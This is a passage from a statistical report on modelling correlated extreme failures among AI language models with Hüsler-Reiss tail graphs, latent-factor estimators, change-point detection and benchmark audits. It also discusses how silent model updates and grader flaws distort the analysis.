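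They then limited the comparison to the three families with more than one model, where pairs from the same family and pairs from different families had nearly equal error rates. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.364 within families and 0.295 across them. With another, it was 0.421 and 0.378. Neither difference was statistically significant when they also matched the models by size. However, this left only 72 combinations of a model pair and a dataset, so the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

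Two models from different families accepted the same false claim about as often as two from the same family. With the first probe, the rates were 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With the second, both were 8.4%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also describes organisational and architectural labels as weak proxies for independent failure.

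### Prompts that are hard for everyone

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program independently and letting the versions vote on the output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which they ran 27 versions, written at two universities from a single specification, on a million tests each. The versions rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

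Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model of this effect the year before. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Even if the teams work entirely independently, the chance that two versions both fail on a random input is

E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var[θ(x)].

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose each version fails half the time on 1% of inputs and 0.5% of the time on the rest. Each version then fails on about 1% of inputs overall, but two versions fail together on about 0.25%, roughly 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

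Jo, Garg and Raghavan found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that question difficulty could explain much of the correlation between language models' errors. They used item response theory to reanalyse the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had studied. When they assumed that all questions were equally difficult, the models' errors were strongly correlated even after accounting for each model's ability. When they estimated each question's difficulty instead, most of this correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

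However, they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the remaining correlations were close to zero, because any weakness these models shared made the affected questions look hard. Adding other developers' models revealed correlations among the OpenAI models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes models from many more developers, a version with two abilities per model split the models into two clusters. The clusters matched the models' developers and families better than they matched subjects such as mathematics.

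Jo and colleagues also prove that some hidden variable can account for any pattern of joint failures. In the extreme case, the variable lists which systems fail on each prompt, so its value fully determines the failures. A hidden variable's fit to the data is therefore evidence of a real common cause only if the model also limits what the variable can do.

Whether difficulty should count as a cause or as background depends on the decision. A hospital that needs a backup system faces the same risk whether two systems fail together because a question is hard or because they learned the same mistake. The difference matters if the hospital is considering a second supplier, because another supplier's system might avoid the mistake but won't make the question easier.

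### One hidden cause and 190 edges

In a large pool, a single hidden cause can produce many edges. Suppose there are 20 systems with Γ = 1 for every pair, and this dependence comes entirely from one hidden factor, such as difficulty. If we could add the factor as a 21st node, it would have Γ = 0.5 and an edge of weight 2 with each system. There would be no edges between the systems themselves.

If the graph leaves out the factor, every pair of systems has an edge. In the electrical picture, the factor is a junction connected to each system by a wire of resistance 0.5. If we remove the junction, we have to connect every pair directly to keep the resistance between any two systems at 1. In a pool of p systems, each direct wire has a conductance of 2/p, so the 20 systems have 190 edges of weight 0.1.

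The edges become weaker as the pool grows because the other systems' scores give a better measure of the difficulty, so any single score adds less. The partial correlation between two systems, which is the correlation left after accounting for all the others, is 1/(p − 1). The last column of the table gives the number of exceedances needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given edge at the 5% significance level, using the prompts where one other system is extreme.

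| Systems | Edges | Weight of each | Exceedances needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 30 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.20 | 640 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.10 | 2,800 |
| 67 | 2,211 | 0.03 | 34,000 |

With 20 systems and a few hundred exceedances, a learning method would find only some of the 190 edges, and which ones would depend largely on chance. The minimum spanning tree would be no more reliable, because all of the roughly 10²³ possible trees have the same total Γ, so sampling noise alone would determine which one the method returned.

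The graph can be more systematically misleading if some systems follow the factor more closely than others. Suppose system A follows the difficulty closely, with Γ = 0.1 between A and the factor, while the other 19 still have 0.5. Each edge between A and another system then has a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.08 for an edge between two of the others. A method that dropped the weak edges would return a star with A at its centre. An evaluator might conclude that developers had trained the other 19 on A's outputs, when the star appears only because A's scores depend least on luck.

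The values of Γ can distinguish these explanations. If A were the centre of a star, any two other systems would have Γ = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, but under the hidden factor they have Γ = 1.

### Separating hidden factors from edges

The latent-variable estimator from Engelke and Taeb, called eglatent, tries to recover the graph that we would see if we knew the hidden factors. It relies on a formula for the precision matrix of the observed systems:

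Θ_observed = S − L, with S = Θ_O and L = Θ_OH Θ_H⁻¹ Θ_HO.

The matrices on the right are blocks of the full Θ. Θ_O covers the observed systems, Θ_H covers the hidden factors, and Θ_OH and Θ_HO link the two. A zero in S means that two systems are conditionally independent given the other systems and the hidden factors. The rank of L equals the number of hidden factors. In the example with 20 equal systems, S has 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every entry of L is 0.1.

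If the hidden factors are few and the remaining graph has few edges, L has low rank and S is sparse. Eglatent looks for such a pair by maximising

log Det(S − L) + ½ tr((S − L)Γ̂) − λ(Σ |S_ij| + γ tr(L)),

where every row of S − L must sum to zero and neither S − L nor L may have a negative eigenvalue. The first two terms are the simplified log-likelihood used by the earlier methods. The penalty on S removes edges. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, so the penalty on it sets some of them to zero and lowers the rank. The analyst chooses λ, which controls the overall strength of the penalties, and γ, which controls the trade-off between hidden factors and edges. A very large γ rules out hidden factors, and a smaller one allows more factors and leaves fewer edges.

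The problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. Unlike EGlearn, eglatent always produces a valid Hüsler-Reiss model.

Engelke and Taeb prove that eglatent finds the right graph and number of hidden factors with high probability if no system has too many direct edges and the hidden factors are few and affect most of the systems. The edges and hidden effects must also be strong enough to stand out from the noise. The number of exceedances required grows with the number of hidden factors and with the square of the largest number of edges at any system, in addition to the p² log p given earlier.

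The example with 20 equal systems does not meet these conditions, because every entry of its L is the same. Because rows must sum to zero, the proof involves another constant matrix, and it works only if L differs from that matrix. The factor must therefore affect some systems at least slightly more than others.

### What eglatent finds in simulations and flight delays

In one simulation, Engelke and Taeb generated 30 observed variables, connected in a ring by 30 edges, and two hidden variables. The EGlearn model with the highest likelihood on separate validation data had 252 edges. Eglatent found the correct number of hidden variables and recovered the ring almost exactly when its penalty gave a high validation likelihood.

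EGlearn estimates the graph of the observed variables alone, so the 252 edges are not simply mistakes. Each hidden variable affects about half of the observed variables and creates an edge between every pair in that half. These edges and the ring's total roughly 240. EGlearn therefore found about the right number of edges for the graph it estimates, but that graph mixes the ring's edges with those created by the hidden variables.

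Eglatent recovered the ring better as the sample grew. With few exceedances, EGlearn could have a higher validation likelihood than eglatent, because eglatent has more parameters to estimate.

Another simulation shows why an evaluator should not treat the number of hidden factors eglatent reports as the true number. Engelke and Taeb generated data on 20 variables with no hidden ones and set k to 200. With γ = 4, eglatent recovered the graph almost perfectly, but on average it also reported some hidden variables. When they raised γ until these nearly disappeared, the graph became much less accurate. With almost no hidden part, eglatent is close to the version of the graphical lasso that fails for extremes. Engelke and Taeb do not yet have a theoretical explanation for why a few false hidden variables help eglatent recover the graph.

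The validation likelihood is better evidence. Eglatent and EGlearn had similar likelihoods in the simulation without hidden variables, but eglatent did clearly better on delays at the 29 southern US airports. Engelke and Taeb split the record into five consecutive periods and tested the models on each period after fitting them on the other four. Eglatent had the higher average likelihood at all three thresholds they tried, and its graph had far fewer edges. Large hubs such as Dallas/Fort Worth seemed more central in that graph than smaller airports. Engelke and Taeb suggest that the hidden factors could be weather or airline strikes, which can affect many airports at once.

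### Using known groups and lineages

*Latent Gaussian and Hüsler-Reiss Graphical Models with Golazo Penalty* (Echave-Sustaeta Rodríguez and Röttger, 2024) extends eglatent with the Golazo penalty, which can differ between pairs of variables and between positive and negative entries of S. This lets the analyst rule out negative edge weights or decide in advance which edges to allow.

An evaluator could use this to test whether the systems' documented history explains their joint failures. One graphical model would include a few hidden factors and allow edges only between systems with a known connection, such as a shared base model. If a second graphical model that also allowed other edges had a clearly higher likelihood on new prompts, the documented history would not fully explain the joint failures.

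Capel and colleagues instead use a block model, which assumes that the variables fall into groups. All pairs within a group have the same entry in Θ, and so do all pairs between the same two groups. Their penalty pulls similar rows and columns of Θ together until they merge, so the method estimates the groups and the entries at the same time. Under certain conditions, it recovers the correct groups as the sample grows.

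A block model for 20 AI systems in four groups has ten separate edge weights to estimate instead of 190. In the example with one hidden factor, all 190 edges have the same weight, so the model describes them with a single number. The method works without information about who made each system, so an evaluator could check afterwards whether the groups match developers, base models or neither. Gorbett and colleagues found a weak effect of family, which is a reason not to fix the groups by developer in advance.

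### Causes shared by only a few systems

A hidden cause that affects only two systems, A and B, looks exactly like an edge between them. In the electrical picture, it is a junction on the wire from A to B, and measurements at A and B cannot reveal it. If its links to A and B each have weight 2, they are equivalent to a direct edge of weight 1.

Asenova, Mazo and Segers (2021), in *Inference on extremal dependence in the domain of attraction*, studied Hüsler-Reiss models on trees whose structure is known but where some variables are unobserved. They proved that the data determine all the parameters exactly when every unobserved variable has at least three edges. They applied this to high water levels on the Seine, using a tree taken from the river map, with measurements at five places and none at two river junctions.

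AI evaluators have no such map, so they cannot distinguish a hidden cause with three links of weight 2 from a triangle of direct edges, each with weight 2/3. A hidden cause can explain any triangle with positive weights in this way.

With four systems, a single hidden cause makes a prediction that we can check. If it is the only link among them, the six edge weights must satisfy

w₁₂w₃₄ = w₁₃w₂₄ = w₁₄w₂₃,

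because each weight is the product of two systems' links to the cause, divided by the same total. Six unrelated direct edges would rarely satisfy both equations.

eglatent may miss common causes specific to one developer, because its guarantees assume that hidden factors affect most of the pool. If three of 20 systems come from the same company and share its safety data, eglatent may well connect all three to each other in S instead of adding another hidden factor. An edge in its graph can therefore still come from a common cause.

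### Finding out what the cause is

The rank of L indicates how many hidden factors there are, but not what they are. With two or more factors, L does not determine how strongly each one affects each system. For example, if difficulty and shared safety data together give a particular L, many other pairs of factors, made by combining those two, would give the same L. Grading errors that affect every system, or a mixture of different kinds of prompts, could also appear as hidden factors.

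Outside information can suggest what a hidden factor represents. Engelke and Taeb mention earlier work on California reservoirs in which the hidden factors closely followed drought and precipitation. An evaluator could estimate a single hidden factor on each extreme prompt from the systems' average log value, then compare the estimate with the prompt's topic, its length or the share of people who answer it incorrectly.

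If a suspected cause can be measured for every prompt, the evaluator can also add it to the table as a column and see which edges disappear. The measurement must be very accurate. In the example with 20 equal systems, an exact measure of difficulty would remove all 190 edges. A measure as noisy as one of the systems, with Γ = 0.5 between it and the true difficulty, would lower the edge weights only from 0.1 to 0.095. Even a measure with Γ = 0.05 would leave them at 0.067, because the 20 scores already estimate the difficulty well.

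Lineage records can show which systems share a base model. When developers release a model's weights but not its history, a statistical test may identify related models instead. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a test that gave three documented descendants of Llama 2 scores between 0.34 and 0.996, while seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored almost exactly zero. But the paper's benchmarks classified distilled models as unrelated to their teachers, so a score near zero does not rule out distillation.

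Failures can also reveal a model's lineage without access to its weights. Chang and colleagues matched models by the prompts they failed on, and always correctly identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from. With 50 random prompts, they were right 98% of the time. They identified the data collection for only 24 of 50 models. All the models had the same kind of post-training, so the method may work less well on commercial systems.

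Records and matching show that two systems are related, but finding out whether the relationship causes their joint failures requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Suppose two systems share a base model, and a developer pretrains a new base for one of them on different data. Going by the results from Chang and colleagues, the correlation between the two systems' failures would fall from 0.984 to 0.779. Repeating the pretraining on the same data would also lower it, to 0.811, so the developer couldn't attribute the whole drop to the change of data. To isolate the effect of the data, the developer would need several pretraining runs on each dataset.

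Such experiments take a lot of computing for larger models. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters each, using about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours per model. Changing only the post-training data takes much less, so the effect of shared safety training would be easier to test.

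## What happens when prompts, models and graders vary or change?

The methods for estimating tail graphs assume that the rows of the score table are independent draws from one fixed distribution. AI evaluations can violate this assumption when prompts come from several populations, developers update the systems, or evaluators revise the grader or the benchmark.

### Hazardous prompts in a mixed test

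Suppose 5% of a test's prompts are hazardous, and every system scores worse on these than on any other prompt. Among the hazardous prompts, the systems' scores are independent.

Each system's worst 5% of prompts are then exactly the hazardous ones. Whenever system A exceeds its 95% threshold, system B does too, so χ appears to be 1. A's worst 1% of prompts are the worst fifth of its hazardous ones. B's scores on hazardous prompts are unrelated to A's, so each of these has a 0.2 chance of also being in B's worst 1%. For the worst 0.1%, the same reasoning gives a chance of 0.02. For any threshold u of at least 0.95, the chance that B exceeds its threshold when A does is (1 − u)/0.05. This falls to zero as u approaches 1, so the systems are asymptotically independent.

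An analyst who fits a Hüsler-Reiss model at the 95% threshold will get a different answer. The hazardous prompts have Pareto values above 20, so A's log value on them is log 20 plus a standard exponential variable. B's log value has the same form, with an independent exponential variable. Each exponential variable has a variance of 1, so the variance of the difference is 2. It is 2 whichever system we condition on, because all the systems have the same exceedances. Apart from sampling noise, Γ̂ is therefore 2 for every pair, and the model gives

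χ = 2 − 2Φ(√2/2) = 2 − 2 × 0.760 = 0.48.

The table compares this fit with the true counts for 100,000 prompts.

| Threshold | Exceedances per system | Shared by A and B | True share | Shared according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 2,400 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 480 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 48 |

The fitted model underestimates joint failures at the threshold used to fit it, but overestimates them by a factor of 24 among the worst 100 prompts.

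Checking whether Γ̂ levels off at higher thresholds wouldn't reveal the problem. At the 99% threshold, A's log value is log 100 plus an exponential variable and B's is still log 20 plus another such variable, so the variance of the difference is still 2. But the average difference grows, from 0 at the 95% threshold to 1.6 at 99% and 3.9 at 99.9%. A Hüsler-Reiss model with Γ = 2 puts B's log value 1 below A's on average when A is extreme. An evaluator should therefore check the averages too, or plot χ(u) against the threshold.

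A better estimator of Γ would not help either, because asymptotically independent systems have no finite Γ to estimate. This applies even to the estimators proposed in *Estimating the Hüsler–Reiss variogram matrix by clipped moments* (2026), which have less bias than the empirical variogram when dependence is weak.

The earlier pair with exponentially distributed difficulty and normal luck also had a Γ of 2 and a χ of 0.48, and there the 0.48 was correct. Difficulty in that example has no upper limit, so the worst answers come from ever harder prompts. Here the hazardous prompts are all equally hard, so only luck determines which of them gets the worst answer.

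### Separating the populations

An evaluator who knows which prompts are hazardous can analyse them separately. Among the 5,000 hazardous prompts, a 95% threshold leaves 250 exceedances per system, and two systems share about 12 of them, as we would expect from independent scores. But splitting a test into ten equal categories leaves each category with a tenth of the exceedances and makes its standard errors about three times as large.

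A compromise is to rank each system's scores within each category and then pool the ranks. This allows some categories to be harder than others but assumes that the dependence between systems is the same in all of them. It also changes which answers count as extreme. In the example, 95% of the exceedances would now be answers to ordinary prompts, and many could be harmless.

Near-duplicate prompts cause a separate problem because their scores are not independent. Asadi, Davison and Engelke (2015), in *Extremes on river networks*, dealt with both problems when they prepared the Danube data. They kept only June, July and August, when heavy rain causes most floods, to exclude the effect of snow melt. This left 4,600 days over 50 years. They then found the day with the highest rank at any station, took the nine days centred on it, kept each station's largest flow in that window and deleted the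 window from the record. Repeating this reduced the 4,600 days to the 428 events that later studies used.

An evaluator could similarly group rewordings of the same request and keep one row per group. But if the row contained each system's worst score, the scores could come from different wordings, and groups with more wordings would look worse. Choosing one wording per group at random and using it for all the systems avoids both problems but discards most of the answers.

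### Changes in one system and changes in dependence

How often each system does badly can change over time, and so can the dependence between systems. Hu and Hou (2024), in *Bootstrap-based Inference for Bivariate Heteroscedastic Extremes with a Changing Tail Copula*, model these changes with separate functions. Each system has a function that describes how often it is extreme at a given time, relative to its average. Another function, R, describes the dependence between systems at that time.

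Suppose a developer updates system A halfway through an evaluation. Before the update, A exceeds its overall 95% threshold on 9% of prompts, and afterwards on 1%. System B exceeds its own threshold on 5% throughout. The dependence does not change, and within each half Γ is 1 and χ is 0.62. Relative to the average of 5%, A's rates are 1.8 and 0.2, so the χ for the pooled data is

½ R(1.8, 1) + ½ R(0.2, 1) = ½ (0.784 + 0.191) = 0.49,

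where R(x, y) = x + y − V(1/x, 1/y) for a Hüsler-Reiss pair. An evaluator who pooled the two halves would underestimate the dependence, although only A's failure rate changed. Ranking A's scores separately before and after the update gives the correct 0.62. The evaluator would then have to report A's improvement separately, because the ranks no longer show it.

The two kinds of change can be hard to separate in real data. Kakampakou, Simpson and Wadsworth (2024), in *Spatial extremal modelling*, studied summer sea temperatures at 510 places in the Gulf of Suez from 1985 to 2015. They removed the trends at each place in four ways, then compared χ(0.95) in the first and last five years. When they ranked the temperatures within each year, dependence seemed to weaken. When they removed smooth trends linked to global temperature and the time of year, it seemed to strengthen. When they also adjusted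 for differences between individual years, they found little or no change, whichever of two methods they used to choose thresholds. An evaluator who reports that systems have begun to fail together more often should therefore check whether the result depends on how the scores were ranked.

Formal tests have a similar limitation. Hu and Hou's test for a change in dependence applies when the two systems' rates of extreme answers change in the same way over time, which is unlikely if a developer updates only one of them.

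### Updates to the systems

Developers can change a system without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several cases. Kirgis and co-authors tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version the same questions again, its answers disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. An evaluator who repeats control prompts to detect updates needs such a baseline, because some answers will change even if the system has not.

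*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a more sensitive check, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a single word or word fragment. The researchers tracked 189 endpoints (the addresses through which providers serve models) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but three of the changes involved models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. A change in these probabilities doesn't necessarily affect a system's severe failures, but it means the evaluator may no longer be testing the same system.

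The main remedy is to run fixed snapshots of all the systems on the same prompts. Evaluators can host models with published weights themselves and keep the weights and software unchanged. For other models, they depend on the provider to offer a dated version and keep it available. If the provider doesn't, evaluators can send each prompt to all the systems at about the same time, with the prompts in random order so that an update doesn't coincide with a change of topic.

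A tail graph fitted to a fixed snapshot also describes only that snapshot. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one users receive. A graph for the documented version might not describe the joint failures of the systems in use.

### A benchmark recommended and withdrawn in 2026

Γ̂ depends only on ranks, so a new grader affects it only by changing the order of the prompts. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. It counts regressions, where a newer model loses an ability that the older one had. For the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with a simple grading prompt and 11.5% with a detailed rubric. Even the lower rate is about equal to the 5% of prompts above a 95% threshold. If a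 similar share of severity scores became wrong, the wrongly scored prompts could replace much of the tail.

The tests in a benchmark can also be wrong, as OpenAI found twice in 2026. In February, it stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

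OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, after four and a half months, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. A filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them, and software engineers, five per task, confirmed 249. In one task, the instructions showed a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two.

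The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of tasks fails 144, fewer than either count of broken tasks, so broken tasks could in principle account for all its failures. Other flaws can hide joint failures. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass.

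These tasks are marked only pass or fail, but a severity score based on the same tests, such as the share of tests a solution fails, would have the same flaws. Removing the broken tasks would reduce the exceedances at a 95% threshold from about 37 per system to about 25. An evaluator should also keep every answer along with its score. After a revision like this one, or like the correction that removed nearly all the joint failures of the 67 models, the evaluator can then regrade the old answers even if the providers have withdrawn the models.

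### Letting the dependence vary

An analyst can let Γ depend on a covariate, such as the date or prompt length, instead of splitting the data. *Regression Type Models for Extremal Dependence* (Mhalla, de Carvalho and Chavez-Demoulin, 2017) does this with smooth curves and applies the method to extreme winter temperatures at two Alpine resorts. In one illustration, a Hüsler-Reiss pair has Γ = 4e^(−2x), where x is the covariate. As x rises from 0.1 to 2, χ rises from 0.37 to 0.89.

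The number of parameters grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems have 45 pairs, so giving each pair its own intercept and slope takes 90 parameters. The matrix Γ must also be valid at every value of the covariate, and edges can appear or disappear as the covariate changes. A simpler model multiplies every entry of Γ by the same function of the covariate. With one slope, this adds a single parameter and leaves the graph unchanged, but it can't describe an update that affects only one system.

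More flexible models can use a lot of data, as an example from finance shows. *Market-Informed Networks for Modeling and Forecast Evaluation of Financial Extremes* (Jungbluth, Lederer and Trimborn, 2026) presents a Hüsler-Reiss model that includes dependence over time. The model gives more weight to observations that are extreme compared with all past data, and to those that resemble earlier joint extremes. This improved forecast scores by 11% to 15% on one-minute returns of large US companies. The data covered 2021 to 2024, and four years of trading give nearly 400,000 one-minute returns per stock, far more than the number of prompts in most AI evaluations.

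Most models that allow dependence to change also assume χ is above zero. Murphy-Barltrop and colleagues warn that these models perform poorly for asymptotically independent data. Their alternative suits such data better, but so far it handles only two variables at a time. In the hazardous-prompt example, adding prompt type as a covariate to a Hüsler-Reiss model wouldn't help, because no finite Γ can describe the independent scores within the hazardous group.

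### Looking for change points with MOPED

Several methods test whether tail dependence has changed at an unknown time. *Statistical Inference on a Changing Extreme Value Dependence Structure* (2022) presents one that requires too much computation for large pools. *MOPED* (McGonigle, Pawley and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method for finding changes in pairwise dependence.

MOPED puts the rows in time order and compares two neighbouring windows of G rows each. In each window, it keeps the k most extreme rows and calculates

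σ_ij = d × the average of X_i X_j / R²

for every pair of the d systems. Here X_i is the square root of system i's Pareto value, and R² is the sum of the squared X values in that row. A larger σ_ij means stronger tail dependence. MOPED measures how much these numbers differ between the two windows, then moves both windows forward by one row and repeats the comparison. A high peak in the difference suggests a change point. To decide how high the peak must be, MOPED shuffles the rows 200 times and records the highest peak each time.

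McGonigle and colleagues tested MOPED on simulated series of 5,000 rows, with G = 1,500 and k = 150. The first row of the table gives the false alarm rate when nothing changed. The other rows give the share of simulations in which MOPED correctly reported exactly one change point.

| Change in the middle of the series | 2 variables | 8 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10–11% | 10–12% | 9–11% |
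| Correlation of a Student t copula switches between 0 and 0.2 | 57% | 77% | 87% |
| Correlation of a Student t copula switches between 0 and 0.6 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch between Student t and normal copulas, same correlations | 39–42% | 69–87% | 96–97% |

In the last row, the variables switch between asymptotic dependence and independence while their correlations stay the same. E-divisive, a general method for detecting changes in a distribution, reported the correct number of changes in only about 2% of those simulations with two variables, but did about as well as MOPED with 15. A version of MOPED that combines several window lengths and thresholds found more of the subtle changes, but its false alarm rate was 43% to 50%.

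McGonigle and colleagues also applied MOPED to brain recordings from newborns, with one observation per second and windows of 1,000 seconds. In one baby, it found two change points, one on each side of a seizure that experts had marked. In babies without seizures, it found few or none, whereas E-divisive found many.

Recording a brain yields 1,000 observations in 17 minutes, but an evaluator has to run every prompt on every system. With G = 1,500, ten systems need 30,000 answers to fill the two windows. The 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints amount to roughly one per endpoint every 20 months. At that rate, a pool of ten systems would have a change about every two months, so the evaluator would need to run 25 new prompts a day to reach 1,500 between changes. A pool of 67 systems would have a change about every nine days, which would require about 165 prompts, or 11,000 answers, a day. New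 model releases would shorten these intervals further.

MOPED also assumes that each system's score distribution stays fixed, but an update can change that too. If the evaluator knows the date of the update, it is simpler to rank the scores separately before and after it and compare the two values of χ(u). With 1,500 prompts on each side and a 90% threshold, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in χ(u) from 0.50 to about 0.66. The mix of prompts must stay the same, because a change of topic could look like a change in the systems.

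### What a graph tells us about the next versions

A tail graph contains no information about how a developer will change a system. An updated version can fail on prompts that the old one handled well. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these cases negative flips and found no universal signal that predicts them.

If the evaluator can run the old and new versions of system A on the same prompts, the Γ between them limits how much A's dependence on other systems can have changed. The distance between two systems is the square root of their Γ. Suppose Γ is 1 for A and B, and 0.25 for A and its successor, so the two versions share 80% of their extremes. These distances are 1 and 0.5, so the distance from the successor to B is between 0.5 and 1.5. Their Γ is then between 0.25 and 2.25, and their χ is between 0.45 and 0.80. Even a small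 update can therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about whether B is still a good backup.

A stronger assumption, that the update adds only changes unrelated to the other systems, gives a single prediction. The successor is then connected to them only through A, so its Γ with B is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and their χ is 0.58. If A and C have no edge, as in the chain A–B–C, the successor and C have none either. The assumption fails if, for example, the developer trained the successor on C's outputs. An evaluator can check it by running A and the successor together with B and C, and testing whether the successor's Γ with B equals its Γ with A plus A's Γ with B, and likewise for C.

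Shared lineage roughly indicates how large the change will be. Chang and colleagues tested small models and found that those sharing a base model failed on more similar prompts than those sharing only pretraining data. A graph is therefore more likely to remain useful after new safety training than after a change of base model.

Röttger and Schmitz fitted their flight-delay models to data from some years and tested them on later years. The same approach can show whether an old graph still works. An evaluator could fit a graphical model to one set of snapshots, replace each system with its successor and run the new versions on fresh prompts of the same kind. The evaluator would then fit a new graphical model to the results from half of these prompts and compare the old and new models' likelihoods on the other half. If the old model does about as well, the evaluator can keep using its graph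 until the next update.

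## Which patterns of joint failure can the model not represent, and what can?

A Hüsler-Reiss model rules out some patterns of joint failure, even when the prompts, systems and graders are fixed and χ is above zero for every pair. It has no separate effect for groups of three or more systems, never makes two systems' extreme values exactly equal, and cannot limit an extreme event to only some of the systems.

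To compare the alternatives, imagine a pool of six systems. One developer made A, B and C, and another made D, E and F. An evaluator has continuous severity scores for all six on 20,000 prompts.

### Effects that involve three or more systems

The Hüsler-Reiss family is the only multivariate Pareto family for three or more variables whose density is built entirely from pairs. Lalancette (2023) derives this in *On pairwise interaction multivariate Pareto models* from homogeneity, the requirement that multiplying all the values by t changes the density by a fixed power of t. Terms that link two variables can meet this requirement only if they are products of logarithms, which leads to the Hüsler-Reiss formula. An analyst who wants a separate effect for triples therefore needs a different family, one without the pairwise form.

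Counting the prompts on which all three systems are extreme shows whether that is necessary. As calculated earlier, if Γ is 1 for every pair among A, B and C, the model implies that B and C are both extreme on 49% of A's extreme prompts. At a 95% threshold, A has 1,000 extreme prompts, so the expected count is about 490, with a standard error of 16. A count of 400 would contradict the model even if it fitted every pair perfectly.

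Estimating the all-fail rate does not require a model either. If all six systems fail on 12 of the 20,000 prompts, the exact binomial 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.031% to 0.105%. Chen uses the lower end of such an interval to decide whether a router is worth building. If the best system fails on 0.5% of prompts, no router or vote can raise accuracy by more than about 0.47 percentage points (0.5 minus 0.031). If that gain is worth less than the router would cost, the evaluator can reject the router without further analysis.

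Direct counts apply only to the threshold the evaluator used. Six systems also form 42 groups of three or more, and many will have too few joint failures for a precise estimate.

### Exactly equal extremes

A Hüsler-Reiss distribution has a density, so it gives zero probability to two systems having exactly equal values. Therefore, no value of Γ can describe a pair of systems whose values are sometimes identical and sometimes unrelated.

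This pattern could arise if A and B use the same search tool and both repeat whatever false information it returns. Suppose the tool causes half of each system's extreme answers, with the same loss for both systems each time, and the other half are unrelated. Then χ is 0.5, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.8. When A is extreme, B's value on the Pareto scale equals A's half of the time, but under the Hüsler-Reiss model with that Γ, the two values are within 10% of each other only about 5% of the time.

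A max-linear model can describe such ties. It sets

Z_i = max(a_i1 ε₁, a_i2 ε₂, …, a_ip ε_p),

where each ε is an independent, heavy-tailed factor that represents one cause of failure, and a_ij measures how strongly cause j affects system i. Each system's coefficients add up to 1. In the example, the causes are the search tool, A's own weaknesses and B's own weaknesses, so the coefficients are (½, ½, 0) for A and (½, 0, ½) for B. A very extreme event almost always comes from a single factor, so the affected systems' values are in fixed proportions. They are equal when the coefficients are equal.

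In their review of graphical models, Engelke and colleagues call the max-linear model "somewhat degenerate" because it has no density. An analyst therefore can't fit it by ordinary maximum likelihood. Real scores also contain noise, so they rarely show exactly fixed proportions.

The common-shock model plays a similar role for pass/fail marks. The evaluator could use one shock for all six systems and a separate shock for each developer's three systems. If all the systems have the same failure rate outside the shocks, this model has only four parameters.

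### Failures confined to one developer

When A is extreme in a Hüsler-Reiss model, every other system's limiting value is a positive multiple of A's. *Extreme Dependence Models* (2015) expresses this through the angular measure, which describes the proportions between the variables during extreme events. In a Hüsler-Reiss model, none of these proportions is zero. D can stay below its threshold on many of A's extreme prompts, but the model cannot represent a D whose failures stay at ordinary severity no matter how bad A's answers become.

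Suppose 40% of each system's extreme events affect all six systems and 60% affect only the three from its own developer, and that Γ is 1 between any two affected systems. Then χ is 0.62 for two systems from the same developer and 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.25 for two from different developers. A Hüsler-Reiss model with the same χ values has a Γ of 1 for pairs from the same developer and 5.4 for pairs from different developers. The table gives the chance that D exceeds its own 95% threshold, ignoring unrelated failures that coincide.

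| A's answer | True chance for D | Hüsler-Reiss model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 43% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 40% | 97% |

Under the model, D looks like a poor backup for A's worst failures, although D is unaffected by 60% of them. The graph would not reveal this mistake because it correctly separates the two developers, with edges of weight 0.64 between systems from the same developer and only 0.024 between those from different developers. An evaluator can find the problem by plotting D's ranks on A's very worst prompts. If the ranks form two clusters, one extreme and one ordinary, the model does not fit.

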